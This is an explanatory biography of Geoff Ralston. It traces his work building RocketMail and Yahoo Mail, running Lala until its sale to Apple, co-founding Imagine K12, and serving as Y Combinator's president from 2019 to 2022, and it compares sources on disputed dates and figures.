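# Geoff Ralston: his career from Yahoo Mail and Y Combinator to AI safety investing

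## Who is Geoff Ralston, and how did he come to build Yahoo Mail?

Geoff Ralston is an American software engineer, executive and investor. In 1996 and 1997 he led the team that built RocketMail, an early email service that people used in a web browser, with their messages stored on the provider's servers. Yahoo bought the company behind it in October 1997 and relaunched the service as Yahoo Mail. Ralston stayed at Yahoo until 2006, ran the online music startup Lala from 2007 to 2009, and in 2011 co-founded Imagine K12, which backed education startups. From early 2019 to the end of 2022 he was president of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley organisation that funded Airbnb and Dropbox when they were new. In 2025 he founded the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF). By the time of his June 2026 podcast interview, Terra's *Early to Every Wave* (2026), his main concern was biosecurity, meaning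 work to prevent, detect and withstand outbreaks of dangerous pathogens.

An angel investor puts their own money into young companies, as Ralston has done more than 100 times, according to INSEAD's biography *Geoff Ralston*. A venture fund pools money that its managers invest in young companies in return for shares. A startup accelerator, such as Y Combinator, funds new companies in groups and advises them for a few months, also in return for shares. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

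Much of the early story relies on Ralston's own memory. He told it at length in the Computer History Museum's *Interview of Geoff Ralston* (2015) and some years later in *Sometimes You Need to Push Yourself and Take Chances*, a profile for Dartmouth, his old college. The evidence for the 1997 sale is better because Yahoo, as a listed company, had to file the terms with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

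### An engineer with a business degree

Ralston learned to program in the mid-1970s at a public high school in suburban Buffalo, New York. The school had a terminal connected by modem to a mainframe, which was rare then, and he told Dartmouth that he still does not fully understand why it had one. His father, a computer science professor, pointed out that Dartmouth was perhaps the most computerised campus in the world. Ralston studied computer science there, played on the tennis team, and spent much of his time in the basement where the programmers gathered. He graduated in 1982.

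He then became a software engineer at Hewlett-Packard in California and stayed with the company for about ten years. Hewlett-Packard more or less paid for his master's degree in computer science at Stanford, through what it called a resident fellowship. It then sent him to France, where he lived for five years and earned an MBA at the business school INSEAD.

His first attempt at a company came out of that course. In his last semester, in 1992, he and three classmates planned an international shopping network that would sell products from different countries, mainly to people living abroad who missed them. They gave up after about three months because they could not see how to reach ordinary consumers when online services such as CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL were not connected to each other. In the interview for the Computer History Museum, Ralston called it an entrepreneurial failure and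 said they probably had not tried hard enough.

Ralston went back to Hewlett-Packard, to a business development job in network management that he hated. In 1993 an old friend asked him on the phone whether he had seen Mosaic, a free browser that displayed text and images together on one page. Hewlett-Packard's internal network had no direct connection to the outside world, so Ralston spent a week or two setting up a proxy server, a machine that relays requests. He thinks he resigned within a week of getting Mosaic running. His boss told him not to leave without an idea. He had none, but he was convinced that this was the worldwide network he had been reading about in science fiction since college. By his own account, he then made every mistake a new founder can make. He launched a few startups before joining one that someone else had started.

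### From a directory to RocketMail

That company was Four11, which its founders had incorporated in California in February 1994. It ran an online white pages directory where users could look up a person's email address or phone number, and it made money mainly from advertising on the directory. Yahoo's *Form 8-K/A* (1997) lists Four11's 1996 revenues as $624,000 and its net loss as nearly $2 million.

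Ralston and his colleagues began to doubt that the directory would last, because people had no reason to return until they needed another friend's address, whereas they opened their email every day. Ralston told Dartmouth that in November 1996 he concluded the company should build an email product immediately. Perhaps three or four web-based email services existed at the time. Most other people with email got it from an employer or a closed service such as AOL, but a free mailbox that opened in any browser required neither.

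Four11 had 25 to 30 employees and mail software is complicated, so the team left storage to another company, NetApp, to let its engineers work on mail. Messages were stored on a "filer", a specialised storage machine made by NetApp. The mail software reached the filer through NFS, a protocol that lets a program read and write files on another machine as if they were on its own disk.

Yahoo Mail started with very little storage by later standards. Ralston remembers that the first filer in service held 200 gigabytes, perhaps 170 to 180 of them usable, and that the goal was to fit 500,000 users on it. His colleague David Nakayama gave the same total capacity when the head of Yahoo Mail asked him about the launch for a company blog post, *yahoo mail announces unlimited email storage* (Kremer, 2007). Nakayama also remembered a planning meeting where the team worried that 2 megabytes per user was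 too little and doubled it to 4. At 4 megabytes each, 200 gigabytes holds 50,000 full mailboxes, so half a million users would fit only if the average person used less than a tenth of the allowance.

RocketMail launched in early 1997, but the evidence doesn't establish the month. Ralston says February, but he also says "four months later" than November, which would make it March. *yahoo mail domains* (2010) also gives March, but it is an unsigned blog post and weak evidence on its own. Yahoo's announcements of October 1997 do not settle the matter. The accounts show that Four11 arranged $1.5 million of equipment leases in February 1997, more than twice its revenue for the whole previous year, but this is consistent with a launch in either month.

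Ralston estimates that the team worked 120-hour weeks. He says that by October, RocketMail was the second-largest web-based email service in the world, after Hotmail.

### The sale to Yahoo

Four11 already supplied Yahoo's online directory. The two companies signed a merger agreement on 7 October 1997, announced it the next day and completed the merger on 20 October. Yahoo's chief executive, Tim Koogle, said in CNNfn's *Yahoo! expands offerings* (1997) that the purchase would let Yahoo expand its communications services. Yahoo Mail launched at the same time, using RocketMail's technology, and Tech Monitor reported that Yahoo would automatically offer a free mailbox to everyone who registered from then on.

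Yahoo paid for Four11 in stock. Under the terms in Yahoo's *Form 8-K* (1997), Four11's owners received 1,654,099 Yahoo shares, counting options and warrants. Tech Monitor valued these at around $92 million, or roughly $56 a share. That is the price usually given for the deal. The number of shares was fixed, so their value moved with Yahoo's stock until the deal closed, which is probably why a figure of $96 million also circulates. Four11 could withdraw if the stock's average price fell below $35.97. CNNMoney's *Yahoo Mail* (2016) wrongly dates the purchase to March 1997, seven months too early.

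Ralston did not want to sell Four11. Of the four people who ran it, he told Dartmouth, he was the least happy about the sale, because he thought they were building something amazing. The company's growth gives his view some support. Revenue in the first nine months of 1997 was $1.95 million, more than eight times the figure for the same months of 1996. His colleagues might have seen it differently because Four11 was short of money. It lost $2.9 million in those nine months and, even after borrowing $500,000 in July, had $694,000 in cash at the end of September, enough for little more than three months at the rate its operations were using cash. Without Yahoo it would have needed new investors quickly, and more RocketMail users meant leasing more machines.

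The decision to merge was not Ralston's, because Michael Santullo, Larry Drebes and the main venture investors held a majority of every class of Four11's shares and had agreed to vote for it. Ralston, Santullo, Drebes and Steve Victorino each signed an agreement not to compete with Yahoo, and they are probably the four managers Ralston had in mind. Nearly thirty years later he told Terra that the belief had been that Yahoo would give the product a bigger platform for growth.

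### Who created Yahoo Mail?

Short descriptions of Ralston often credit him with more than he claims. Terra introduces him as the man who "created RocketMail". A catalogue entry from the Computer History Museum (2015) says he formed an email startup that Yahoo then bought, but in the interview it describes, he calls Larry Drebes one of the co-founders of Four11 and does not count himself among them. The other founder was Michael Santullo, the chief executive, who led the company from a two-person startup to the sale, according to the biography in Zero G Talent's *michael santullo*. This directory site is a weak source, but the merger papers are consistent with its account, since Santullo and Drebes are the only individuals among the large shareholders whose votes Yahoo secured in advance.

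Ralston joined Four11 rather than founding it, and became its vice president of engineering. In that post he "led the creation" of RocketMail, according to EdSurge's *Geoff Ralston*. INSEAD gives the credit to "Geoff and his team".

In the 2007 blog post, Kremer called Nakayama "the developer of RocketMail" and did not mention Ralston. Kremer was writing for Yahoo, where Nakayama was still a senior engineer and Ralston no longer worked, so the omission may mean little. The two descriptions are compatible if Nakayama did much of the development and Ralston ran the department. Ralston is the only source for the claim that the idea began with him, when he told his colleagues in November 1996 to build email. His claim is plausible given his job, and none of the other three managers gives a competing version in these accounts. The evidence supports saying that Ralston led the team that built RocketMail,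 whose technology Yahoo then offered to its own audience as Yahoo Mail.

### At Yahoo, 1997 to 2006

Yahoo had about 300 employees when Ralston arrived, ten times as many as Four11, and having a boss again was a shock to him. He ran an engineering group that included Mail. Growth was the main problem. In 2015 he remembered daily sign-ups rising from 1,000 to 10,000, then to 100,000 and eventually to a million. In 2026 he spoke of tens of thousands a day. He didn't say when sign-ups reached either level, and the lower figure is safer to use for the early years.

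Yahoo had left storage to NetApp, whose filers were not designed for such a load, and they broke. When one failed, its users could not reach their mail, and Ralston's engineers, who all carried pagers, stayed up through the night while the machine rebuilt its file system. Ralston recalled tense meetings with NetApp's chief executive, Dan Warmenhoven, his former boss at Hewlett-Packard, in which Yahoo threatened to switch suppliers. Yahoo needed to move from 99 percent reliability, which allows more than three and a half days of failure a year, towards 99.99 percent, which allows less than an hour. NetApp had to change how it tested and supported its machines. Yahoo, which had at first ordered a filer every two or three months, ended up installing nearly one a day. Ralston told the Computer History Museum that Yahoo lost some users' data early on, through its own engineering mistakes and almost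 never through NetApp's.

He moved from engineering into general management, spending several years as senior vice president in charge of the Communications Business Unit before becoming chief product officer. His biographies do not date these moves, but he was chief product officer by May 2005, when Yahoo hired the interface designer Larry Tesler, a veteran of Apple and Xerox, to report to him, according to Daily Research News' *Yahoo! Appoints User Experience Veteran* (2005).

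In those years Yahoo Mail grew into one of the two largest services of its kind, and then faced a new competitor in Gmail. When Google announced Gmail in April 2004, with 1 gigabyte of free storage, Yahoo still offered the 4 megabytes that the RocketMail team had chosen seven years earlier. Hotmail, the other market leader, offered 2, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Hotmail Strikes Back* (2004). Both companies charged for extra storage, and Yahoo's price was nearly $50 a year for 100 megabytes, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Yahoo Promises Unlimited EMail Storage* (2007). In June 2004 Yahoo began offering 100 megabytes for free. Las Vegas Sun's *yahoo boosts storage for e mail customers* (2004) reported the change alongside Google's tests of Gmail. By the following March the free allowance was 250 megabytes, and Yahoo announced that it would rise to 1 gigabyte from late April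 2005.

The response seems to have kept Yahoo's users. In March 2007 its mail service was still nearly five times the size of AOL's, the fourth largest. Nakayama said that year that Yahoo received more mail every ten minutes than RocketMail's entire original capacity of 200 gigabytes.

Ralston was responsible for the early engineering, which he describes in firsthand detail, but his part in Yahoo's response to Gmail is harder to establish. He held senior posts throughout that period and very likely had a say, but other people spoke for the product. Brad Garlinghouse, vice president of communications products, discussed the competition with Gmail in Associated Press' *Yahoo updates e-mail to compete with Google and Microsoft* (2004). Andy Spillane, vice president of Yahoo Mail, announced the gigabyte of storage, as Gray reported in *Yahoo Mail Gives a Gig* (2005). These reports don't name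 Ralston in connection with the decisions.

Ralston did not stay long as chief product officer. In January 2006, Search Engine Watch's *Yahoo's Senior VP of Engineering to Become Chief Product Officer* (2006) passed on a report by the technology journalist Om Malik that Ash Patel would take over the job. Malik wrote that Ralston was leaving for "parts unknown". Several other executives had left Yahoo in the preceding weeks.

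## What did he do between Yahoo and Y Combinator?

Ralston next joined Lala, an online music service in Palo Alto, California. Bill Nguyen, a serial entrepreneur, launched it in 2006 with several co-founders, and Ralston was again not one of them. His EdSurge biography lists him as chief executive from 2007 to 2009, but the end date is doubtful. The journalist Jon Healey quoted Ralston as chief executive in the Los Angeles Times' *Fourth time's a charm* (2008). In *Lala snips some of the ties that bind Web songs*, Healey (2009) called Nguyen chief executive, and by then Nguyen was also giving the company's interviews. Because Healey knew Ralston had held the job, a mistake is less likely, and Ralston may have handed over the role some months before the company was sold.

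### Songs for ten cents

Lala went through four versions in less than three years. At first, members swapped CDs by post and paid the company $1 per trade. In June 2007 it opened a free streaming service with an online "locker" for people's own music, but the software was buggy and the company soon withdrew the free listening. Visitors could then hear any song once before they had to buy the MP3. In NewsOne's *Lala.com Gives Digital Music Another Try*, Nguyen attributed the changes to the CD exchange's lack of scale and to too many imitators of the free service.

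Ralston presented the fourth version to the press in October 2008. The first listen was still free. For 10 cents a customer could buy a "web song", the right to stream a track from a browser as often as they liked but not to download it. An MP3 cost 89 cents, or 79 for someone who already had the web song. According to Hits Daily Double, the record labels had never before licensed a permanent right to a song without the customer receiving a file. Ralston told Healey, "This is the last format. It's metadata." He meant that the customer was buying a pointer to a single master copy on Lala's servers.

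The locker worked on the same principle. A program scanned the customer's hard drive, and any song it recognised appeared in the locker immediately, so the customer only had to upload the rest. Healey tried it on his 14,000 tracks. It recognised half of them, and he gave up on uploading the others after nine hours, when 1,436 had uploaded.

Ralston's main measure of success was how many songs people bought per thousand listens. He thought 30 or 40 would be good, and the early figure was about 120. But few people were listening. In October 2009, Nguyen said Lala had about 100,000 customers and revenues below $10 million, according to InternetNews' *Apple Buys Music Service Lala* (2009). He told Fortt (2009), in *The anti-iTunes arms dealer*, that a paying customer spent about $67 a year, which would come to $6.7 million if all 100,000 were paying. Apple's iTunes had more than 70 percent of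 digital music sales in the United States, and other sites streamed songs for free. Customers also couldn't play web songs without a computer and an internet connection. Lala had an iPhone app to fix that, but as of October 2009 it hadn't submitted the app to Apple for approval.

### The Facebook deal and the sale to Apple

Facebook could have brought Lala the listeners it lacked. In a lecture that Y Combinator (2019) released as a podcast, Ralston said that Facebook had chosen Lala to be "Facebook music". His team spent six months on the agreement, the most complex of his career, and negotiated with every label and music publisher. Mark Zuckerberg cancelled it one to three weeks before it would have been finished. Ralston said "we were lost" because Lala had worked on nothing else for so long.

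Ralston is the only source for this episode, but the timing is plausible. He puts the cancellation about six months before the sale to Apple, around mid-2009, and Nguyen said in October 2009 that Lala had been talking to Facebook for almost a year.

Two smaller deals followed in October 2009. One let Facebook users send each other songs as gifts and pay through Facebook's system. In the other, Google began to show playable songs in its search results, and Lala supplied the music for about half of those links, according to Associated Press' *Apple in talks to buy Lala.com* (2009). Ralston told Terra that these deals restored some momentum, but that he and his colleagues believed the company's future was limited and looked for a buyer. This agrees with a New York Times report from the time, relayed in Gizmodo's *Apple Is Now in the Streaming Music Business*, that Lala had approached Apple.

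Apple confirmed the purchase on 4 December 2009 but did not disclose the price. MacRumors' *Apple's Purchase Price for Lala* (2009) cited figures of about $80 million from MediaMemo and $17 million from TechCrunch, which also reported that Lala still held $14 million in cash. The Wall Street Journal reported $85 million, according to iClarified's *Apple Snatched Lala So Google Couldn't?* (2009). Ralston said in the lecture ten years later that the price was "almost $100 million".

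Warner Music Group's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2010) gives the only sum from the sale in an official filing. Warner had bought a minority stake in Lala for $20 million in 2007 and received about $9.0 million in the sale, less than half of what it had paid. That amount is consistent with a total price of either $17 million or $80 million, so it doesn't settle which is right. Warner had put in $20 million of the $35 million that Lala raised, and the same share of $17 million is $9.7 million. But MediaMemo's report also implies that investors had valued Lala at more than $160 million in 2008. At that valuation, $20 million would buy at most an eighth of the company, and an eighth of $80 million is $10 million.

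Part of the disagreement may come from what each source counted. Aubrey Johnson, in *The Amazing Story of How a Savvy Entrepreneur Sold Two Companies*, gives a price of $80 million plus another $80 million in bonuses for employees who stayed. Johnson was a designer who worked with Lala people after the sale, so his account is second-hand. He writes that Nguyen used a low offer from Nokia and another from Google to bargain with Apple, until Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, passed him a number on a piece of paper over dinner at Jobs's house.

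Ralston does not appear in that story, but he told Terra about a meeting at the same house, perhaps on the same evening. Eddy Cue, who ran Apple's music business, wanted to buy Lala and brought its leaders to Jobs for approval. Jobs spent much of the meeting telling stories about Apple. He said that when he returned to the company, it had $5 billion in sales and $6 billion in expenses, so he only had to find a billion dollars of things Apple did not need to do and say no to them.

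Ralston says this is what he remembers most from his time with Jobs. Later, as president of Y Combinator, he held what he called "priority office hours". He asked founders to imagine that their company was worth a billion dollars five years from now, and to work out which of today's decisions had got it there. He cared most about what they would have to turn down.

### What became of Lala?

Apple closed the service at the end of May 2010, less than six months after buying it. TechCrunch's Michael Arrington had expected something like this. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lala purchase price disputed, Kodak storewide sale, more* reported that he believed Apple wanted the engineers and the Google deal more than the product. Several of the engineers left with Nguyen for his next startup, Color, and some returned to Apple after Color failed.

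Lala was "a precursor to Apple Music", as Terra's episode notes put it, only in the loose sense that it streamed songs first. Apple Music, launched in 2015, has a much better documented predecessor in Beats Music, a subscription service that Apple had bought the year before. Apple Music is also a subscription service, and Lala's executives argued against subscriptions, comparing them to gyms that make more money the less their members turn up. Lala was more like iTunes Match, which Apple introduced in 2011 and which also recognised the songs on a customer's computer to spare them the upload. Cult of Mac's *The Inside Story Of How Apple Bought Music Startup Lala* mentions iTunes Match alongside the purchase but gives no evidence that Lala's software or staff were behind it. Former Lala engineers may well have worked on it, but none of these accounts says so.

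### Imagine K12

After Lala, Ralston wanted to do something in education. In 2011 he, Tim Brady and Alan Louie started Imagine K12, an accelerator for companies that made products for schools. (K–12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to the twelfth and last grade.)

They copied the model from Y Combinator, with the approval of its co-founder Paul Graham, whom Ralston had met when Yahoo bought Graham's company Viaweb. Both accelerators later used the same contract, the SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. A SAFE usually has a valuation cap, the highest company value at which it turns into shares. If the cap is $5 million and the later round values the company at $10 million, the early investor gets shares at the $5 million price, twice as many for each dollar as the new investors.

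Imagine K12 funded dozens of companies before it merged with Y Combinator in 2016. 20VC's *Y Combinator's New President, Geoff Ralston on The Single Most Important Perspective* (2019) lists among them ClassDojo and Remind, two apps that connect teachers with families, and Panorama Education, which runs surveys for schools. It also calls Imagine K12 the world's first educational technology accelerator, but that claim comes from a guest's biography and needs better support.

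### Partner at Y Combinator

Graham also suggested that Ralston become a partner at Y Combinator, which Ralston says helped him and his colleagues learn how to run an accelerator. Most of his biographies date this to 2011, but Ohanian (2012) announced it in *Welcome Geoff* on 27 January 2012, calling him the newest partner. Ralston might have started informally some months earlier, or the biographies may be counting from the start of Imagine K12, where he stayed a full partner. Ohanian also credits him with founding Four11, but Ralston had joined it as an employee.

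A partner at Y Combinator helps choose the companies in each batch, the group that goes through the programme together, and then advises them. Ralston told Terra that he helped founders understand what their startup was for and believe in it, but founders from the 2013 and 2015 batches remembered a tough adviser who asked the questions they should have been asking themselves. They were congratulating him on becoming president, so they were inclined to speak well of him.

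He was also investing his own money, mostly in companies around San Francisco. In *A Guide to Seed Fundraising* (2016), written for founders raising their first outside money, Ralston calls venture capitalists professionals and angels like himself amateurs. He writes that angels typically invest $25,000 to $100,000, decide faster than venture capitalists, and give more weight to emotion.

In the guide, Ralston advises founders to raise money once they know who their customer is and the product is spreading quickly. He calls growth of 10 percent a week for several weeks impressive. At that rate, the number of customers would multiply about 140 times in a year. To work out how much to ask for, founders can assume that an engineer costs $15,000 a month all in, so five engineers for 18 months need $1.35 million. He tells them to try not to give up more than a quarter of the company. He says the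 value of a company with two programmers and a few thousand users depends on what an investor can be persuaded to believe, because no formula can determine it.

Ralston's *YC's Essential Startup Advice* (2017) is broader and less his own. GeekWire's *Essential startup advice* names Michael Seibel, another partner, as co-author, and much of the text collects the sayings of Graham, Sam Altman and other colleagues. It advises founders to launch a mediocre product right away, talk to the people who use it, and improve it. It says ten customers with a burning problem are worth more than a thousand with a passing annoyance. It also argues that startups die "of suicide not murder", so competitors hardly matter in the first year or two.

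One passage in the essay seems to draw on Ralston's time at Lala, though it does not mention the company. It says that founders love to chase big deals with large companies, which "take too long, cost too much, and often fail completely". The essay also tells founders to ignore large companies that might want to buy them. Ralston's own record sits awkwardly with that advice, because both of the startups he was known for were sold to larger companies, and Lala had sought a buyer. However, the advice is for companies at the very beginning, and Lala was on its fourth version by then.

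### Startup School

Y Combinator could advise only the companies it funded, a small part of those that applied. Ralston and another partner, Adora Cheung, ran Startup School, a free ten-week online course for everyone else. More than 13,000 companies applied to the course in 2017. Y Combinator alumni volunteers advised about 2,800 of them, 1,587 finished, and Y Combinator later funded 38, according to Ralston's *Announcing Startup School 2018*. For 2018 the organisers added $10,000 grants for 100 participants and took no shares in return.

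On 20 August 2018, eight days before the course began, Y Combinator sent acceptance emails to thousands of companies it had no room for. VentureBeat's *Y Combinator accepts 15,000 startups into its online school* (2018) reported that all 15,000 applicants received one, when the usual intake was about 3,000. Silicon Hills News instead reported about 11,000 acceptances and 4,000 rejections. These figures fit better with the organisers' apology, which referred to "many" applicants, not all. The software may have swapped the acceptance and rejection emails, since the number of rejections is close to the number of places.

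Two hours later the 11,000 received a rejection from a no-reply address. By then many had told their spouses and investors, or posted the news online. After the outcry, Cheung, Pham and Ralston (2018) apologised the same day and let every applicant in. They had limited the places because they doubted their systems could support so many companies, according to the email quoted in The Next Web's *Y Combinator accidentally accepts 15,000 companies to a course*. They would now use the error as an opportunity to find a way to support them all.

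About 5,000 companies finished the 2018 course, three times as many as the year before, though the completion rate was lower. Y Combinator interviewed 391 of them for its next batch and accepted more than 60, which made up 30 percent of that batch, as Kevin Hale said in Y Combinator's *Updates for Startup School 2019 and Office Hours with Kevin Hale* (2019). One founder whose company Y Combinator had meant to reject later wrote that it won one of the $10,000 grants. Hale and Cheung ran the course in 2019, and Ralston, by then president, gave the closing lecture and told the founders about Lala and Facebook.

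## What did he change as president of Y Combinator?

In 2019 Y Combinator funded about 200 companies in each of its winter and summer batches. It paid each company $150,000 for 7 percent of its shares, up from $120,000 before Michael Seibel's *New Standard Deal* (2018). For three months the founders met partners for advice in "office hours" and gathered once a week for dinner and a talk. The batch ended with Demo Day, when every company presented to investors. Ralston told Dartmouth that each batch became a tight-knit group, much like a class of college alumni.

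Sam Altman, president since 2014, was responsible for all of Y Combinator. Under his *YC Changes* (2016), Seibel was chief executive of the accelerator and Ali Rowghani was chief executive of the Continuity fund, which invested larger sums in Y Combinator companies as they grew. Y Combinator also had 18 full-time partners in May 2019, according to an answer on Hacker News, the discussion site it runs. Ralston therefore took over an organisation in which other people ran the daily programme, and Seibel announced several of the changes that followed.

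### How Ralston got the job

Altman gave up the presidency on 8 March 2019 and was to stay on as chairman (Somerville, 2019, *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*). The announcement said that he wanted more time for OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI research company, and had passed his daily duties to other partners (quoted in People Matters, *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator's President Sam Altman to step down*).

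Ten weeks later, on 20 May, Altman (2019) named Ralston as the new president. He praised Ralston's broad knowledge and his thinking about the future, and called him a coworker everyone liked. The two had often interviewed applicants together, and Altman could not remember a single major disagreement about whether to fund a company. He thought Ralston was the best person to make Y Combinator last for a very long time.

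Altman now described his future role as adviser, and he later had no formal tie to Y Combinator, according to Newcomer's *Y Combinator = Growth*. In a May 2024 post on X, Graham denied that Y Combinator had fired Altman. He wrote that he and his co-founder Jessica Livingston had asked Altman to choose between the two organisations once he was going to run OpenAI full time, and that they would have been happy for him to stay.

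Ralston took questions on Hacker News after the announcement. His first priority was the summer batch, which would begin in a couple of weeks. He also promised to make sure that Qi Lu, who was about to launch YC China, had everything he needed. He said the rest would take some time to figure out.

### The end of YC China

Lu, a former executive at Microsoft and Baidu, had joined in 2018 to build a Chinese version of the accelerator. Y Combinator's *Applications for YC China Fall 2019 Are Open* (2019) invited companies to a three-month programme in Beijing. More than 1,700 applied, and 22 presented at the first demo day on 16 November 2019. Y Combinator closed YC China five days later.

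Y Combinator (2019) attributed the decision to the change in leadership, after which its strategy had gone back to supporting startups from Silicon Valley. Chinese companies could still apply to the American programme. Lu kept his team and continued to support the 22 companies through his own new accelerator, MiraclePlus. According to Sun, in *Ex-YC China head Lu Qi on spinning off Y Combinator's Chinese arm*, Lu said that a third of the companies already had investment offers and that he did not regret the decision.

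Lu's account of the timing is hard to reconcile with Ralston's promise. Sun reports that Y Combinator first raised closing the Chinese arm in May, when Ralston took over. Pandaily's *Y Combinator Suddenly Shuts Down Chinese Subsidiary YC China* dates the first official proposal to early May, about when applications opened and before Ralston told Hacker News that he would help Lu. Ralston may have been undecided, or unwilling to discuss a private negotiation in public. But both dates come from journalists' summaries of what Lu said, and an error of three weeks would remove the contradiction.

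Relations between the United States and China probably contributed to the withdrawal. Caixin Global's *VC Firm Y Combinator Pulls Out of China Amid Souring Investor Sentiment* (2019) cites the trade war and the limits on American investment in China that the Trump administration was considering that September. If Lu is right about May, the proposed limits came too late to start the discussion, but they may have helped to settle it.

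### Remote batches

The pandemic arrived near the end of the winter 2020 batch. Y Combinator held Demo Day a week early and only online, as its *YC S20 Batch Updates* confirmed that March. Founders had expected to present at Pier 48, a large event space in San Francisco, but investors instead got a sparse website and many video calls. "It sucks," said Jake Mor, the founder of a fitness app, in BloombergQuint's *An Elite Startup School Graduates Its First Class in the Pandemic*.

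On 20 April, Seibel announced in *YC S20 Remote Batch* (2020) that the whole summer batch, including admissions interviews, would take place by video. Y Combinator had rushed the March Demo Day and, after hearing feedback, decided that founders needed a live event. In August, founders presented over Zoom for two days, with one minute for each company, under the plan that Seibel (2020) published in July.

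Ralston reported in his *2020 — Year in Review* that partners held 3,600 hours of individual and group sessions for the summer batch, 50% more than in earlier batches. That is a little under 18 hours for each of the just over 200 companies. The August Demo Day led to more than 28,000 introductions between founders and investors. Ralston wrote that the summer batch and both online Demo Days ran "flawlessly", which overstates how well the March one went. He added that it would take time to see how successful the companies were.

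Batches stayed fully remote through 2021. In summer 2022, Y Combinator brought back some in-person meetings, with a retreat at the start of the batch and a weekly meetup in San Francisco, where it had also opened an office.

### More money for each company

Ralston changed Y Combinator's standard investment twice. On 26 June 2020, his *A New Standard Deal* announced a cut from $150,000 to $125,000 for the same 7 percent stake, starting with the winter 2021 batch. Y Combinator also limited its right to invest in a company's later funding rounds to 4 percent of each round. Together with newly raised money, these changes were meant to pay for as many as 3,000 more companies over the coming years. The smaller investment alone would save $75 million across 3,000 companies.

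The second change, on 10 January 2022, raised the total to $500,000. Y Combinator still paid $125,000 for 7 percent, and added $375,000 through a second SAFE. This SAFE has no valuation cap of its own, but its "most favoured nation" clause gives Y Combinator the best terms the company later offers another investor. Nathoo explains in *The Y Combinator Deal* that the extra share is fixed only when the company raises money from others.

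If the next investor gets a SAFE with a $10 million cap, Y Combinator's $375,000 buys 3.75 percent. Added to its other 7 percent, that makes 10.75 percent before later rounds dilute it. With a $5 million cap, the total is 14.5 percent. Founders whose startups other investors value least therefore give up the most equity for the same money.

This helps explain the deal's mixed reception. O'Brien (2022), in *What do YC's new terms mean for European investors?*, described the new terms as a way to take more ownership. TechCabal's *What African founders think about the new $500,000 Y Combinator deal* reported that some investors found no fault with the deal, while others worried about founders in emerging markets who might not raise much after the programme. Newcomer (2022), in *What Insiders Think About YC's New Deal Terms*, thought it could push out angel investors. Four to fifteen angels would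 together invest $375,000, according to the figures in Ralston's fundraising guide.

In late 2021, when Newcomer asked about Y Combinator's 7 percent, Ralston said, "It could be eight. But seven feels pretty good." About a year later, in his *2022 YC Year in Review*, he defended the larger sum as protection in a downturn, writing that $500,000 would usually be enough to carry a thrifty startup through to better times. The deal also committed Y Combinator to spending much more. At the standard rate, the companies it funded in 2021 cost about $94 million and those it funded in 2022 about $327 million. Y Combinator still offers the $500,000 deal under his successor.

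### Did Y Combinator grow too fast?

Y Combinator began with eight companies in 2005 and took twenty batches to pass one hundred. It had been running out of offices and parking spaces at its building, but remote work removed those limits. Y Combinator's *2021 — YC Year in Review* lists 350 companies in the winter 2021 batch and 402 in the summer batch, a total of 752 for the year. The winter 2022 batch had 414, so the two largest consecutive batches totaled 816.

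Ralston (2021) defended the growth in a March blog post. Investors had complained about large batches from the beginning, and he wrote that they were still wrong. He argued that the thousands of applicants included hundreds of companies worth funding, and that a larger batch gave founders more people to learn from and sell to. The outages at Yahoo Mail had taught him what happens when a service adds users too quickly, but he thought Y Combinator had been careful. It had hired more partners, written software to run the programme, and split each batch into smaller groups so that partners could know their companies well.

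By the end of the year Ralston was talking to Newcomer about having 1,000 companies in a single batch. Ralston thought this would take at least ten more partners and that the same percentage of companies would succeed. Newcomer thought the idea made financial sense, because the cheques were then small and a few more big successes would pay for many failures. But he had also heard from investors who were following Y Combinator's companies less closely.

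This was a serious problem if founders joined for Y Combinator's reputation. A founder who had taken the software company Rippling through the programme commented under Newcomer's article that nobody should give up 7 percent for $125,000, and that founders did it because they could then raise millions more from other investors. A TechCrunch columnist called the growth "the beginning of the end" and asked whether the Y Combinator name would still get a founder a meeting if 1,000 companies had it.

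Other founders welcomed the larger batches. One from the summer 2018 batch answered the column in *Will 1,000 company batches kill Y Combinator?* (2021), arguing that Y Combinator existed to increase the number of startups in the world and was never meant to filter them for investors. In GrowthMentor's *Doing Y Combinator a Second Time*, a founder who went through the program in 2016 and again in 2021 found the larger batch more international and especially useful to companies that sell to other businesses, because it had more potential customers.

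Then Y Combinator cut the summer 2022 batch to 240 companies, 42 percent fewer than in the winter. The Information, which broke the news, attributed the cut to the downturn in the economy and venture funding, and noted the mounting criticism of Y Combinator's size. Y Combinator denied that it was responding to critics or to the cost of the larger cheques, according to TechCrunch's *Venture investors to founders* (2022). Applications rose from 17,000 for the winter batch to 19,000 for the summer one, so the share accepted fell from 2.4 percent to 1.3 percent.

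African startups were cut more than most. Their number fell from 24 to 8, according to People of Color in Tech's *YC's Latest Batch Cuts African Startup Presence By More Than Half* (2022). Ralston had told Newcomer that great founders exist in every country, and the remote batches had made it easier to fund them.

In 2026 Ralston gave Terra a different explanation for the cut. He said Y Combinator had grown "probably a little bit faster" than it should have, and that the partners were uncomfortable about whether they could give every startup enough attention. The downturn may still have determined when they acted. But Ralston was now conceding part of the criticism he had dismissed in 2021, because the partners themselves shared investors' concern that large batches strained them. Neither explanation comes with evidence on how the startups performed.

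### Handing over to Garry Tan

Ralston told Newcomer that he wanted to build an institution that was "durable and solid", and that Y Combinator's founders agreed it should still exist in 100 years. As part of this, Ralston (2020) announced in November 2020 that "partner" would become a job title instead of membership in an exclusive club, and that every employee would get a share of the profits.

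Ralston became chief executive as well as president, but the date is uncertain. In May 2019 Seibel confirmed that he himself was still chief executive of the accelerator, and in an article in late 2021 Newcomer called Ralston only president. Ralston's resignation letter, *Welcome Home, Garry Tan* (2022), gives both titles. Seibel's later title was managing director, which suggests that Y Combinator had by then dropped Altman's system of separate chief executives.

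In the letter, dated 29 August 2022, Ralston announced that he would leave at the end of the year and wrote that his goal had been to make Y Combinator an institution that would "endure for decades". He told Mathews (2022), in *Early-stage VC firm Initialized Capital loses last co-founder*, that the pandemic had changed his perspective and he wanted to spend the next part of his career on new things. The search for a successor had begun earlier that year. While still president, he had already told Dartmouth that he was thinking about what to do next, and there is no sign that the smaller summer batch forced him out.

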